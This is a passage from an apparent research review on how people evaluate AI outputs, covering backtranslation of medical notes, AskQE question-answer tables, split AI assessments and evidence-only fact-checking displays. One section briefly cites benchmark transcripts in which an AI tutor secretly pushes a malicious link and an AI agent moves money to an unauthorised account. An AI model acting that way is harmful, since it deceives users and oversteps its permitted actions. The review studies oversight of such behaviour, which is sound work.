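Mehandru and colleagues tested that kind of decision using 28 sentences from six real emergency-department discharge notes, translated into Chinese with Google Translate. They chose the sentences partly for their complexity and for words with several meanings, so errors were more common than in ordinary notes. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it carried.

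The 65 physicians knew no Chinese. For each of 28 sentences, they decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence. They went through all the sentences without help, and then again with feedback. Thirty got a quality label and 35 got a backtranslation, also from Google Translate. They were instructed to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the note with the patient, and to ignore legal concerns.

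The labels came from a quality estimation model whose scores ran from −1 to 1. To turn the scores into words, the researchers had one bilingual physician judge 125 sentences from simulated consultations, and used the judgments to set two cut-offs:

| Model score | Label, in short | Adequate translations | Inadequate translations | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.101 | Meaning is consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
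| 0.072 to 0.101 | Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Below 0.072 | Preserves only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The middle band covers less than 2% of the score range, but it contained five of the nine most dangerous translations.

Physicians with labels had a confidence-weighted accuracy of 19.6, compared with 8.6 for those with backtranslations. The formula can't give a result above 1, so the published figures must be the scores times 100. The actual scores, 0.196 and 0.086, are both low. If physicians had reported an average confidence of 3.5 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, these scores would mean that about 64% and 56% of their decisions were right.

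The label group also scored higher before it saw any labels, at 11.2 against 7.9. Labels raised its score by 8.4 points, a significant gain, while backtranslation raised the other group's by only 0.7. About 3 points of the final 11-point gap therefore existed from the start.

The results for dangerous translations went the other way. Mehandru and colleagues published the share of physicians who decided correctly on a sample of sentences, including six of the nine rated as moderate risk or worse:

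| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A painkiller, and not drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| A drained knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy and three drugs for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

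The labels explain much of this pattern. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, so physicians read that the Chinese retained most of the meaning, and about half or more of them were willing to hand each one over. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and 80% withheld it. The physicians seem to have followed the labels fairly closely, but the labels were too favorable for several harmful translations. The middle label also doesn't show which part of the meaning is missing, and losing the dose of an antibiotic matters far more than losing the word "please".

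The backtranslation group did better on the 13 inadequate translations but considerably worse on the 15 adequate ones, so it did worse overall. A sentence from the survey shows how this could happen. In the English, the patient was in hospital because of "a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". The backtranslation read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The tenses are wrong and "vein injection" sounds odd, so a careful physician might well withhold the Chinese translation. The quality label for the same translation said that its meaning was consistent with the source.

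Afterwards, physicians rated how confident they would be in using their system in clinical work. The label group averaged 2.6 out of 5 and the backtranslation group 1.6. In the Czech and Estonian experiment, by contrast, backtranslation reassured people. People may have been responding to the quality of the English they saw, which was mostly smooth in the Czech and Estonian experiment and often clumsy in the one with physicians.

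When asked what feedback they would like, the physicians most wanted a yes-or-no indicator of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories. All of these are explicit feedback, and physicians had missed more of the dangerous errors when given that kind of feedback.

### Why the four-way experiment came out differently

In the later experiment by Ki and colleagues, backtranslation helped people accept good translations as well as reject bad ones. Compared with the best explicit feedback in each study, it had its advantage in opposite places:

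| | Physicians, Chinese | Four-way experiment, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Better results on good translations | Quality label | Backtranslation |
| Better results on bad translations | Backtranslation | Written explanation (by a small margin) |

A likely reason for this reversal is that the explicit feedback erred in different directions in the two studies. The label model was lenient, so physicians shared more of everything, including harmful translations. Llama 3's explanations tended to point out flaws, so people shared less of everything, including good translations. The effects might have been swapped if the labels had been strict and the explanations lenient. The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback can't explain the reversal, since both studies compared the two kinds.

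Backtranslation itself made physicians wary of good translations but made people in the four-way experiment more willing to share them, probably largely because the test sentences differed. The four-way experiment used fluent Spanish, which probably came back as clean English apart from the planted errors. The physicians saw real machine translations of notes that someone had written quickly. One source sentence began "Please START taking and Doxycycline", with a word apparently missing before "and". Even a perfect translation of that sentence would look odd when translated back into English.

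The language pair may matter as well. Chinese verbs don't change form to show tense, so the return pass often has to guess it, which could be how "had a loss of consciousness" became "lose consciousness". There is also evidence that machine translation of medical text has been less reliable for Chinese than for Spanish. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), professional translators graded Microsoft's Azure AI Translator against human translations on 148 sections from 34 real discharge instructions. They found errors that could affect care in 52% of the machine-translated Chinese sections and 7% of the Spanish ones, compared with 20% and 7% of the human-translated sections.

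Other results for Chinese are better. The review *Beyond translation* describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of discharge-instruction sentences correctly in both languages. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. If 90% of sentences are correct, a section of four sentences has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error. Both studies tested translation out of English, so they are only indirect evidence about translation back into English.

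Most participants in the four-way experiment could also read some Spanish words, and many medical words look alike in English and Spanish. If the backtranslation contained something odd, they could look at the Spanish to see whether the oddity was already there. The physicians could not check Chinese characters this way.

The translation system is a less convincing explanation, because both studies used Google Translate to translate the text back. It may have improved in the two years between the studies, but we can't tell from either one how much that mattered. The participants also differed, and a physician who pictures a patient taking the wrong dose may withhold a translation that someone else would send to an imaginary neighbour.

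The two experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributed. The simplest explanation is that backtranslation works well when a good translation is easy to read when translated back. When even good translations come back clumsy, people can still use backtranslation to catch dangerous errors, but they also reject many good translations.

### Return passes by newer models

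Newer models should introduce fewer errors when they backtranslate a good translation. But they might also hide more errors in bad translations, because a model that has learned what medical instructions usually contain could replace a mistranslated instruction with a typical one.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that Somers's findings reflect the systems of his time. They ranked six versions of leading open models by how well text survived a round trip, and the ranking almost matched users' ratings of the same models (a correlation of 0.94). When they told models to translate difficult constructions faithfully, the models reproduced awkward phrasing instead of smoothing it over.

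Model rankings average over many texts, though, but the sender has to judge one. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites a 2020 study in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used backtranslation to rank 3,000 English translations of passages in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by risk. The riskiest fifth contained 67% of the major errors, but only 23% of the translations in that fifth had one. That is over three times the rate in the whole set, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen many risky passages. A simpler score that needed no backtranslation did about as well.

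A common worry is that when a model translates its own output back, the translation will look better than it is. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. On an automatic measure of similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, the back-translated documents averaged 0.950 when the same model translated in both directions and 0.949 when a different model translated back.

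This is good evidence that models don't just undo their own quirks, but several models could still repair the same error in the same way. The measure also scores a whole document, so one wrong word, such as "severe" in place of "mild", would hardly change the score. Translations by human professionals scored only 0.92 to 0.94, probably because professionals rephrase more freely. This suggests that the measure partly favors literal translation.

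Oksanen directly measured how often backtranslation hides errors, using 5,332 errors planted in farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages. A small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the faulty sentences back into English. The planted error was visible in 87% of the backtranslations. In another 8%, the English was garbled at that point, and in 5% the backtranslation restored the original meaning. These figures exclude one type of error that the automatic scoring couldn't judge reliably. Changed numbers were visible in 97% of cases, but swapped opposites, such as "on" for "off", were visible in only 70%. Confusing "mild" with "severe" is an error of this second type.

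Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, as a company might do to get better translations. Standard quality scores rose, but the share of visible errors fell to 67% and the share of hidden ones rose to 23%. The effect was largest where the translation had weakened "must" to "should", an error the model now hid 62% of the time. In one case, an Estonian sentence said that used oil *should* be collected, but the backtranslation said it *must* be. In the training manuals, the English often had "must" where other languages used a plain imperative, so the model had learned to put "must" into instructions whatever the original said.

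These rates show how much a clean backtranslation should reassure the sender. Let $b$ be the share of translations that are bad, $m$ the share of bad ones that the return pass hides, and $f$ the share of good ones that come back with a suspicious difference. Then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 8% of translations are bad. Oksanen's scoring rules flagged a difference in about 24% of the unaltered translations before training and 17% after.

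| Return pass | Bad, if the English comes back clean | Bad, if it comes back different |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6% | 26% |
| After training | 2.4% | 28% |
| After training, if every error is a weakened "must" | 6.1% | 16% |

With the untrained model, finding no differences is very reassuring, but about three in four differences are false alarms. After training, finding no differences lowers the risk of a weakened obligation only from 8% to 6.1%. These calculations assume that the sender notices every difference, but she may miss some. An automatic comparison can also fail. An AI model that Oksanen tried as a judge usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent.

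EuroLLM-1.7B is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures won't carry over to leading models. None of the four 2026 studies had people make decisions with the backtranslations, either. The risk that a backtranslation fills in the expected wording probably does carry over, and how the sender asks for one can make it worse. If she asks a chatbot to translate its Spanish back into English in the same conversation, her original notice is still part of the model's input, and the model can copy it. She can easily avoid that problem by starting a new conversation and asking for a literal translation with no corrections.

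## Question-answer tables and other structured breakdowns

A sender who compares her notice with its backtranslation has to find the important difference herself, and she can easily overlook a missing "not" in a long sentence. A question-answer table helps her find it by splitting both texts into small pieces and lining them up. The tables in the four-way experiment came from AskQE, a method Ki and colleagues designed to find serious errors for people who can't read the translation.

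### From a sentence to a table

AskQE has five steps:

1. GPT-4o extracts "atomic facts" from the source, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A sentence yields 3.6 on average.
2. A small classifier checks whether the source entails each fact, meaning that the fact must be true if the source is. About 3.1 facts per sentence pass.
3. Llama 3 writes questions based on the source and the remaining facts, about 3.4 per sentence.
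4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English. Llama 3 then answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
5. The software compares the two answers to each question.

One of the paper's examples is a sentence about 7,162 COVID-19 cases. In the English, 2,692 patients (37.6%) had an underlying condition or risk factor and 4,470 (62.4%) had none. The researchers planted an error in the Spanish that swapped the two groups, so that the 2,692 patients had no condition and the 4,470 had one. The questions are shortened here:

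| Question | From the English | From the backtranslated Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases are there? | 7,162 | 7162 |
| How many patients had a condition? | 2,692 | 4470 |
| What percentage had a condition? | 37.6% | 62.4% |
| How many had none? | 4,470 | 2692 |
| What percentage had none? | 62.4% | 37.6% |

Every figure in the Spanish sentence is correct and in its original place, so someone comparing two full English sentences would see matching numbers and might well stop checking. In the table, four of the five answers are clearly different.

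For automatic use, AskQE averages the similarity $D$ of the two answers over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(a_i^{\text{source}},\, a_i^{\text{back}}\right)$$

If $D$ is 1 for an exact match (ignoring commas) and 0 otherwise, this translation scores 0.2. Ki and colleagues also tried measures that give partial credit for shared words or similar meaning.

### What the table can miss

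The second column comes from the backtranslation, so the table can't show an error that backtranslation has repaired. Ki and colleagues expected such repairs to be rare. When they had GPT-4 check for planted critical errors after backtranslation, about 10% of altered meanings, 12% of additions and 13% of omissions were no longer identifiable.

Llama 3 was also tested answering straight from the foreign text, and this did much worse at separating serious errors from harmless ones. That test compared English answers with answers in another language, which is hard for a model trained mostly on English. A current model could probably read the Spanish and answer in English, which would avoid errors from a separate translation back into English. But it might still answer as if a mistake in the Spanish weren't there.

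An error can also remain in the backtranslation but go undetected because no question asks about it. Suppose a notice tells parents to give 5 ml of a medicine twice a day, after meals, for seven days. If the questions ask only how much, how often and for how long, all three answers will match even if the translation changes "after meals" to "before meals". Ki and colleagues measured whether their questions were varied, readable and answerable from the source, but not how much of the source the questions covered.

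A question can even contain the fact it should test. "Which patients have mild symptoms?" may get the answer "most children" from both texts, even if the backtranslation has "severe", because the model tends to give an answer whether or not the question fits the text. Another of the paper's examples suggests this tendency. The English gave the size of coronavirus genomes as 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases, but the Spanish translation left out the lower figure. Asked for the lower limit, Llama 3 answered "31.7 kilobases" from the text without it. The mismatch was still visible only because the made-up answer happened to differ from the correct one.

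Additions are even harder to catch, because all the questions come from the source. In one example, the source was "mandatory real-name registration for public transit cards", and the Spanish translation added that people must also register their address. The first question asked whether real-name registration was mandatory. The answer was "yes" for both texts, so the table would have shown no difference with that question alone. The second question asked *what* was mandatory, which was open enough for the answer to include the address.

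On a word-overlap measure, translations with additions that changed the meaning scored 0.809 on average, almost the same as translations with harmless changes (0.812 to 0.840). Translations with omissions averaged 0.746, and those with altered meanings averaged 0.475. Writing some questions from the backtranslation as well could help reveal additions. For example, the source has no answer to "Must people register their address?", so that question would expose the addition.

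The table can also raise false alarms. The researchers swapped some words for synonyms in the Spanish translation of an instruction ending "throw it away, and then wash your hands". The answers from the backtranslation were "Discard it" and "Clean your hands". Neither matched exactly, so the translation scored 0, while the translation with the added address scored 0.5. A person reading the two tables would easily see which difference mattered.

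### AskQE without a reader

Ki and colleagues tested AskQE as an automatic detector on machine translations of biomedical texts from English into five languages. Professional translators had already marked the errors. The right decision was to accept a translation if its worst error was minor and reject it if it had a major or critical error.

| Method | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| AskQE, by shared words | 75.8% |
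| AskQE, by similarity of meaning | 63.8% |
| Similarity of the source and the whole backtranslation | 68.9% |
| xCOMET's overall score | 63.8% |
| xCOMET's marked errors | 61.0% |

AskQE scored higher, but there are strong signs that it did so by accepting almost every translation. The researchers also tested a simpler rule, which rejected a translation if it had too many mismatched answers. Accuracy was 42% with a threshold of one mismatch, 68% with three and 74% with five. The average translation had only 3.4 questions, so very few could reach five mismatches. With that threshold, the rule rejected almost nothing and was still about as accurate as AskQE's best version.

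The error counts in the paper's appendices support the same conclusion. Of the 2,126 major errors, 2,102 were in translations where AskQE's decision differed from the one based on the professionals' marks, as were 138 of the 141 critical errors. AskQE should have rejected all of those translations, so it must have accepted nearly every translation with a serious error. Its accuracy mostly reflects how many translations in the collection were acceptable, and the other methods may have scored lower partly because they rejected more.

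The exact-match scores suggest why it had so much trouble. They give the share of answers that differed in wording:

| Type of translation | Worst error | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Harmless change | 32% |
| Planted errors | Added meaning | 35% |
| Planted errors | Omission | 40% |
| Planted errors | Altered meaning | 64% |
| Real machine translation | Neutral | 57% |
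| Real machine translation | Minor | 59% |
| Real machine translation | Major | 59% |
| Real machine translation | Critical | 62% |

With planted errors, a mismatch between answers is twice as likely when the change alters the meaning as when it is harmless. In real machine translations, mismatches are nearly as common in harmless translations as in dangerous ones, because machine translation and backtranslation both reword the text. The blue colouring that marked differing answers in the four-way experiment would therefore be little help in identifying dangerous translations, and the reader would have to read the answers.

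People in that experiment evidently did read them, since the tables improved their decisions. But Ki and colleagues used planted errors, which seem much easier to spot, judging by the table above.

A newer model could compare the answers by meaning instead of wording, which would probably help an automatic detector a lot. Comparing meanings would also make the table more explicit, because the model would determine which differences mattered and the sender would have to trust its selection.

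### Two opinions on one car

AskQE breaks down a text, but a system can also break down its own advice. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each car's asking price three times: from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. The third answer was the advice, and half of the participants also saw the first two.

| What people saw | Without explanations | With explanations |
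|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% because people followed the AI more often. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, the separate assessments raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, which could be chance ($p = 0.074$). But they made people more likely to follow correct advice (74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% without the assessments) and less likely to override wrong advice (35.8%, compared with 41.9%).

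The researchers had expected the assessments to help most when they conflicted, since a conflict could warn people that the overall advice was unreliable. To test this fairly, they chose 64 car listings so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right.

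| | Assessments hidden | Assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflicted: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments conflicted: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People took agreement as confirmation, so they caught a third fewer of the AI's mistakes. Conflict did not change what they did.

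Their reaction to agreement was less foolish than it looks. Suppose that two assessments of a yes-or-no question are each right with probability $p$, and that $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2\rho\,p(1-p)}$$

If two opinions are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has a 90% chance of being right. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance is 81%, and if they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 75%. Outside the experiment, agreement would usually be some evidence that an answer is right, though weaker evidence than people might assume when both opinions come from the same model. Participants also never learned the right answers, so they could not discover that agreement was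 uninformative in the experiment.

It is harder to say why they ignored conflict. They could see that the photographs and the specifications supported different conclusions, but nothing on the screen indicated which to believe. The explanations didn't help, because each assessment's explanation covered only its own evidence, and the researchers had kept any mention of conflict out of the explanation of the overall advice. Explaining why the two assessments differed might have been more useful, and Mishra and colleagues suggest testing this.

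### The AI's two likeliest answers

Another way to let people examine an AI's advice is to show its second most likely answer as well as its first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, give its two most likely answers to a question with a short explanation of each. They used questions on which the model had low confidence, because human help should be most valuable there. The 122 test questions covered web research, long stories, science, puzzles, and transcripts in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

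Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority answer for each question rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

| | Unaided | With two answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| AI's own answer was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points |

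Only the first gain is statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied too heavily on the AI. They also found that people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, which fits that conclusion.

This contrast is less stark than it sounds. The AI got more questions wrong than right, so the smaller gain, on the questions it got wrong, still accounts for about a third of the overall improvement. The two gains differ by 12 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −2 to 26. The experiment shows that two answers help when the AI is right, but leaves open whether they also help when it is wrong.

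The display always showed two different answers, however sure the AI was, so the second answer did not work as the warning it could have been. The disagreement was no more informative than the agreement between the car assessments. People also seemed to favour whichever answer came first. On some of the science questions and puzzles, the right answer came second, and most people did not choose it.

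Suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. When people had a suggested answer to a question about a long story, they knew what to look for and could go back and find the relevant passage. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested true-or-false expressions, people tended to accept the suggestion to avoid working through the logic. On 15 of the 191 questions in the full low-confidence set, neither suggestion was right, and most people who saw the suggestions answered incorrectly, although most people without help answered correctly.

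### Splitting a question into subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested subtask delegation, which breaks up the question instead of the answer. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks (nearly nine on average), answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could comment on the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

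The table gives the number of test questions answered correctly. The two columns that involve people use the majority answer.

| Type of question | Questions | People unaided | AI alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
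| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Suspicious assistants | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Most of these groups are tiny, so a difference of two or three questions means little. The web research result is still the most encouraging, because people and AI together did better than either alone. Nearly half of the subtasks went to people. The web research questions often required several facts, and people could look up the ones the AI was unsure of.

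However, people's answers can't have contributed much to the improvement on long stories, because only 0.5% of those subtasks went to people and the score is the same as the AI's own.

Splitting the science questions into subtasks did harm because solving them required combining several kinds of expert evidence at once. On some questions, the AI answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9 and still reached the wrong conclusion. In those cases, no subtask went to a person, so nothing in the process prompted anyone to question the result.

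The failure on suspicious assistants was complete. In one transcript, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the subtasks dealt with spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of them asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Guessing would have got some of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the final answers no longer addressed the question. (The paper's introduction gives the change on these tasks as zero, but its appendix shows that accuracy fell *to* zero.)

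The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to where human help was needed. On the full set of transcripts, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A system that requests help only when its confidence is low will miss errors made with high confidence.

### What makes a mismatch useful

A mismatch has to be diagnostic, meaning that it appears more often when the output is wrong. As with convincing explanations, the ratio matters, in this case the rate of mismatches in wrong outputs divided by the rate in right ones. This ratio was exactly 1 in the used-car experiment, by design, and also 1 for the two most likely answers, because they always differed. For a single answer in an AskQE table, the ratio based on exact-match figures is about 2 when a planted error alters the meaning, but less than 1.1 for critical errors in real machine translations.

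Question-answer tables may still work on real translations because the sender can interpret the answers, although by that measure they hardly should. She knows that "throw it away" and "discard it" mean the same thing, and that 37.6% and 62.4% don't, so she can ignore most of the harmless mismatches that mislead the software. She also knows that the first column is right because it comes from her own text, so when an answer differs, the fault must lie in the translation, the return pass or the way the model answered. A car buyer with two conflicting assessments knows that one is wrong but has no trusted reference for deciding which.

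A sender without medical knowledge could misinterpret some mismatches. She might not know that "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are the same drug, or she might confuse "hypertension" with "hypotension", which looks nearly identical but means the opposite. A glossary or a short definition might help her more than another question.

Matching answers may be the greater danger. If people take agreement between two car assessments as proof, a sender may well take a table of matching answers the same way, even when no question covered the mistranslated phrase. Showing the full backtranslation beside the table would let her look for what the questions left out. Nobody in the four-way experiment saw both, and Ki and colleagues left combinations of feedback to future work.

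## Evidence shown without a verdict

Backtranslations and question-answer tables come from the translation itself, and a model generates most of the text the sender compares. Evidence comes from an outside source, such as a web page, an article or a dictionary. For the notice about mild symptoms, it could be a bilingual dictionary's entry for *graves*, or a sentence about severe symptoms from a hospital leaflet published in both languages. The experiments below concern factual claims, not translations, but their participants faced a similar choice between trusting an AI's answer and checking it.

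Evidence is implicit feedback only when it comes without a verdict. Most AI systems give both together, so researchers have to separate them to find out which one people act on.

### An AI fact-checker shown in parts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this with a fact-checker they built at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check single sentences from a chatbot's answers, such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The checker splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, and copies the most relevant quotes word for word. It then explains what the quotes imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

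The 1,918 test sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each one accurate or inaccurate. The AI checker matched their labels on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for ordinary raters recruited online, who could search the web. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the raters. Human judgment is most useful on these sentences, and a display that passes on the checker's mistakes can do the most damage there.

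Jain and colleagues then recruited ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Eight saw different combinations of the search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and everyone who saw the evidence also saw the search results. The tenth group saw a debate, made up of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All the displays included a warning that the information could be misleading.

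| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(One of the paper's captions puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

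Showing only the evidence was the one display that significantly improved on no help. These raters never saw the checker's verdict. Their accuracy was 8 points higher than that of unaided raters on sentences where the verdict was right, and the evidence did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by almost 15 points when the checker was right, but lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. With the confidence score added too, raters reached 84% when the checker was right, but again did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance when raters do worse with help than without it on sentences the checker misjudged.

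The overall gain from evidence is less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the evidence display was the best of nine. If none of the nine had any effect, the chance of at least one differing this clearly from the unaided group would be up to about 19%. Evidence was significantly better than the debate and than a display of verdicts with confidence scores but no evidence, but not significantly better than the display with reasoning and verdicts.

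The results are stronger when split by whether the verdict was right or wrong. Evidence helped on correctly judged sentences (p = 0.009), and reasoning with verdicts did harm (p < 0.001). It is less certain that evidence did no harm on wrongly judged sentences, because the groups were small enough that a loss of five or six points could have gone undetected.

### Why the quotes helped more than the conclusions

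The checker may find the right pages but give the wrong verdict, in which case a person who sees only the quotes can still reach the right answer. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be why evidence did no harm. They point out that they split the sentences by the final verdict alone, and they didn't check whether the evidence was sound.

The sample output in their paper, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, shows what a reader can gain from the quotes. In the checker's reasoning, adults need 40 mg a day and 100 g of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source. But one of its quotes gives the content as highly variable, generally between 5 and 50 mg per 100 g. The verdict may still be right, but the reasoning leaves out this lower range, which a reader can find only in the quotes.

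The search results alone contained much of the same material in raw form, but they didn't help, and they took raters the longest to get through. Raters seem to have benefited from seeing the few relevant sentences the checker found in the results, without its interpretation of them. This saved effort but not time, because raters spent longer on each sentence with every display than without help.

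The debate didn't help when the checker was right or hurt when it was wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, arguments for both sides reduced the damage from wrong verdicts compared with a single explanation. Here, the comparison was with people who had no help, and those people did 2.4 points better, a difference that could be chance. This may not have been a fair test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the checker to argue both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display, so many may have skipped it.

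A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance either. In three further groups, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Among raters without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the checker misjudged from 61.4% to 67.1%, so they were apparently trying harder. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did far worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Among raters offered the bonus, those shown evidence reached 72.4% accuracy overall, compared with 68.9% for those without help, a gap that was no longer significant.

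### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues ran a later wave with the same pool of raters, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%. That is almost the same as the 69.8% that less practised raters had reached with reasoning and verdicts. Practice seems to have made people better at judging sentences for themselves, but those who were given a verdict made little use of the improvement. (The two displays differed slightly, since only the later one included the confidence score.)

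It is less clear that individual raters learned. People who are good at a task may be more likely to return to it, which would raise the average even if nobody improved. Either way, a display that helps newcomers can be useless or harmful to raters who stay.

The later wave also casts doubt on the paper's most prominent result, which is about dividing decisions between the checker and people. If the checker decides the sentences it is confident about and people decide the other 280 by majority vote, accuracy over all the sentences is 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. This is complementarity, though the researchers chose the confidence cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences. Accuracy was 91.3% when the people had evidence, and the evidence seems to account for the increase of two percentage points.

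But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the ratings with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. Individual raters in that round got 75.1% of the difficult sentences right with evidence, and practised raters in the last wave got 74.1% right without help. When Jain and colleagues ran both conditions side by side, the combined system reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Most of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

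The sender of a Spanish notice is likely to remain closer to the newcomers, since she rarely finds out which translations were wrong.

### Passages, full articles and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared evidence with explanations more directly, and their results agree with the first wave of the DeepMind study. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce.

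One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. Nobody was given more than one of these. The paper reports how often each group was right and how often it accepted the AI's answer, and the rates for right and wrong answers follow from those two figures:

| What people could check | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
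|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in catching errors is very large. People with explanations accepted about three in five wrong answers. They were nearly as accurate overall only because most of the answers were right and they accepted almost every answer.

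This experiment didn't test explanations fairly. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer it was given. The model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, but participants were mostly reading justifications that they believed were checks. An AI that checked the answers would have done less harm. The results for the article and the paragraphs don't have this problem.

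People trusted the AI that had produced the answers more when they saw explanations (an average of 5.4 out of 7) than when they saw paragraphs (4.3) or the full article (4.1). But they didn't rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article, so asking users whether they trust an explanation could miss its main effect.

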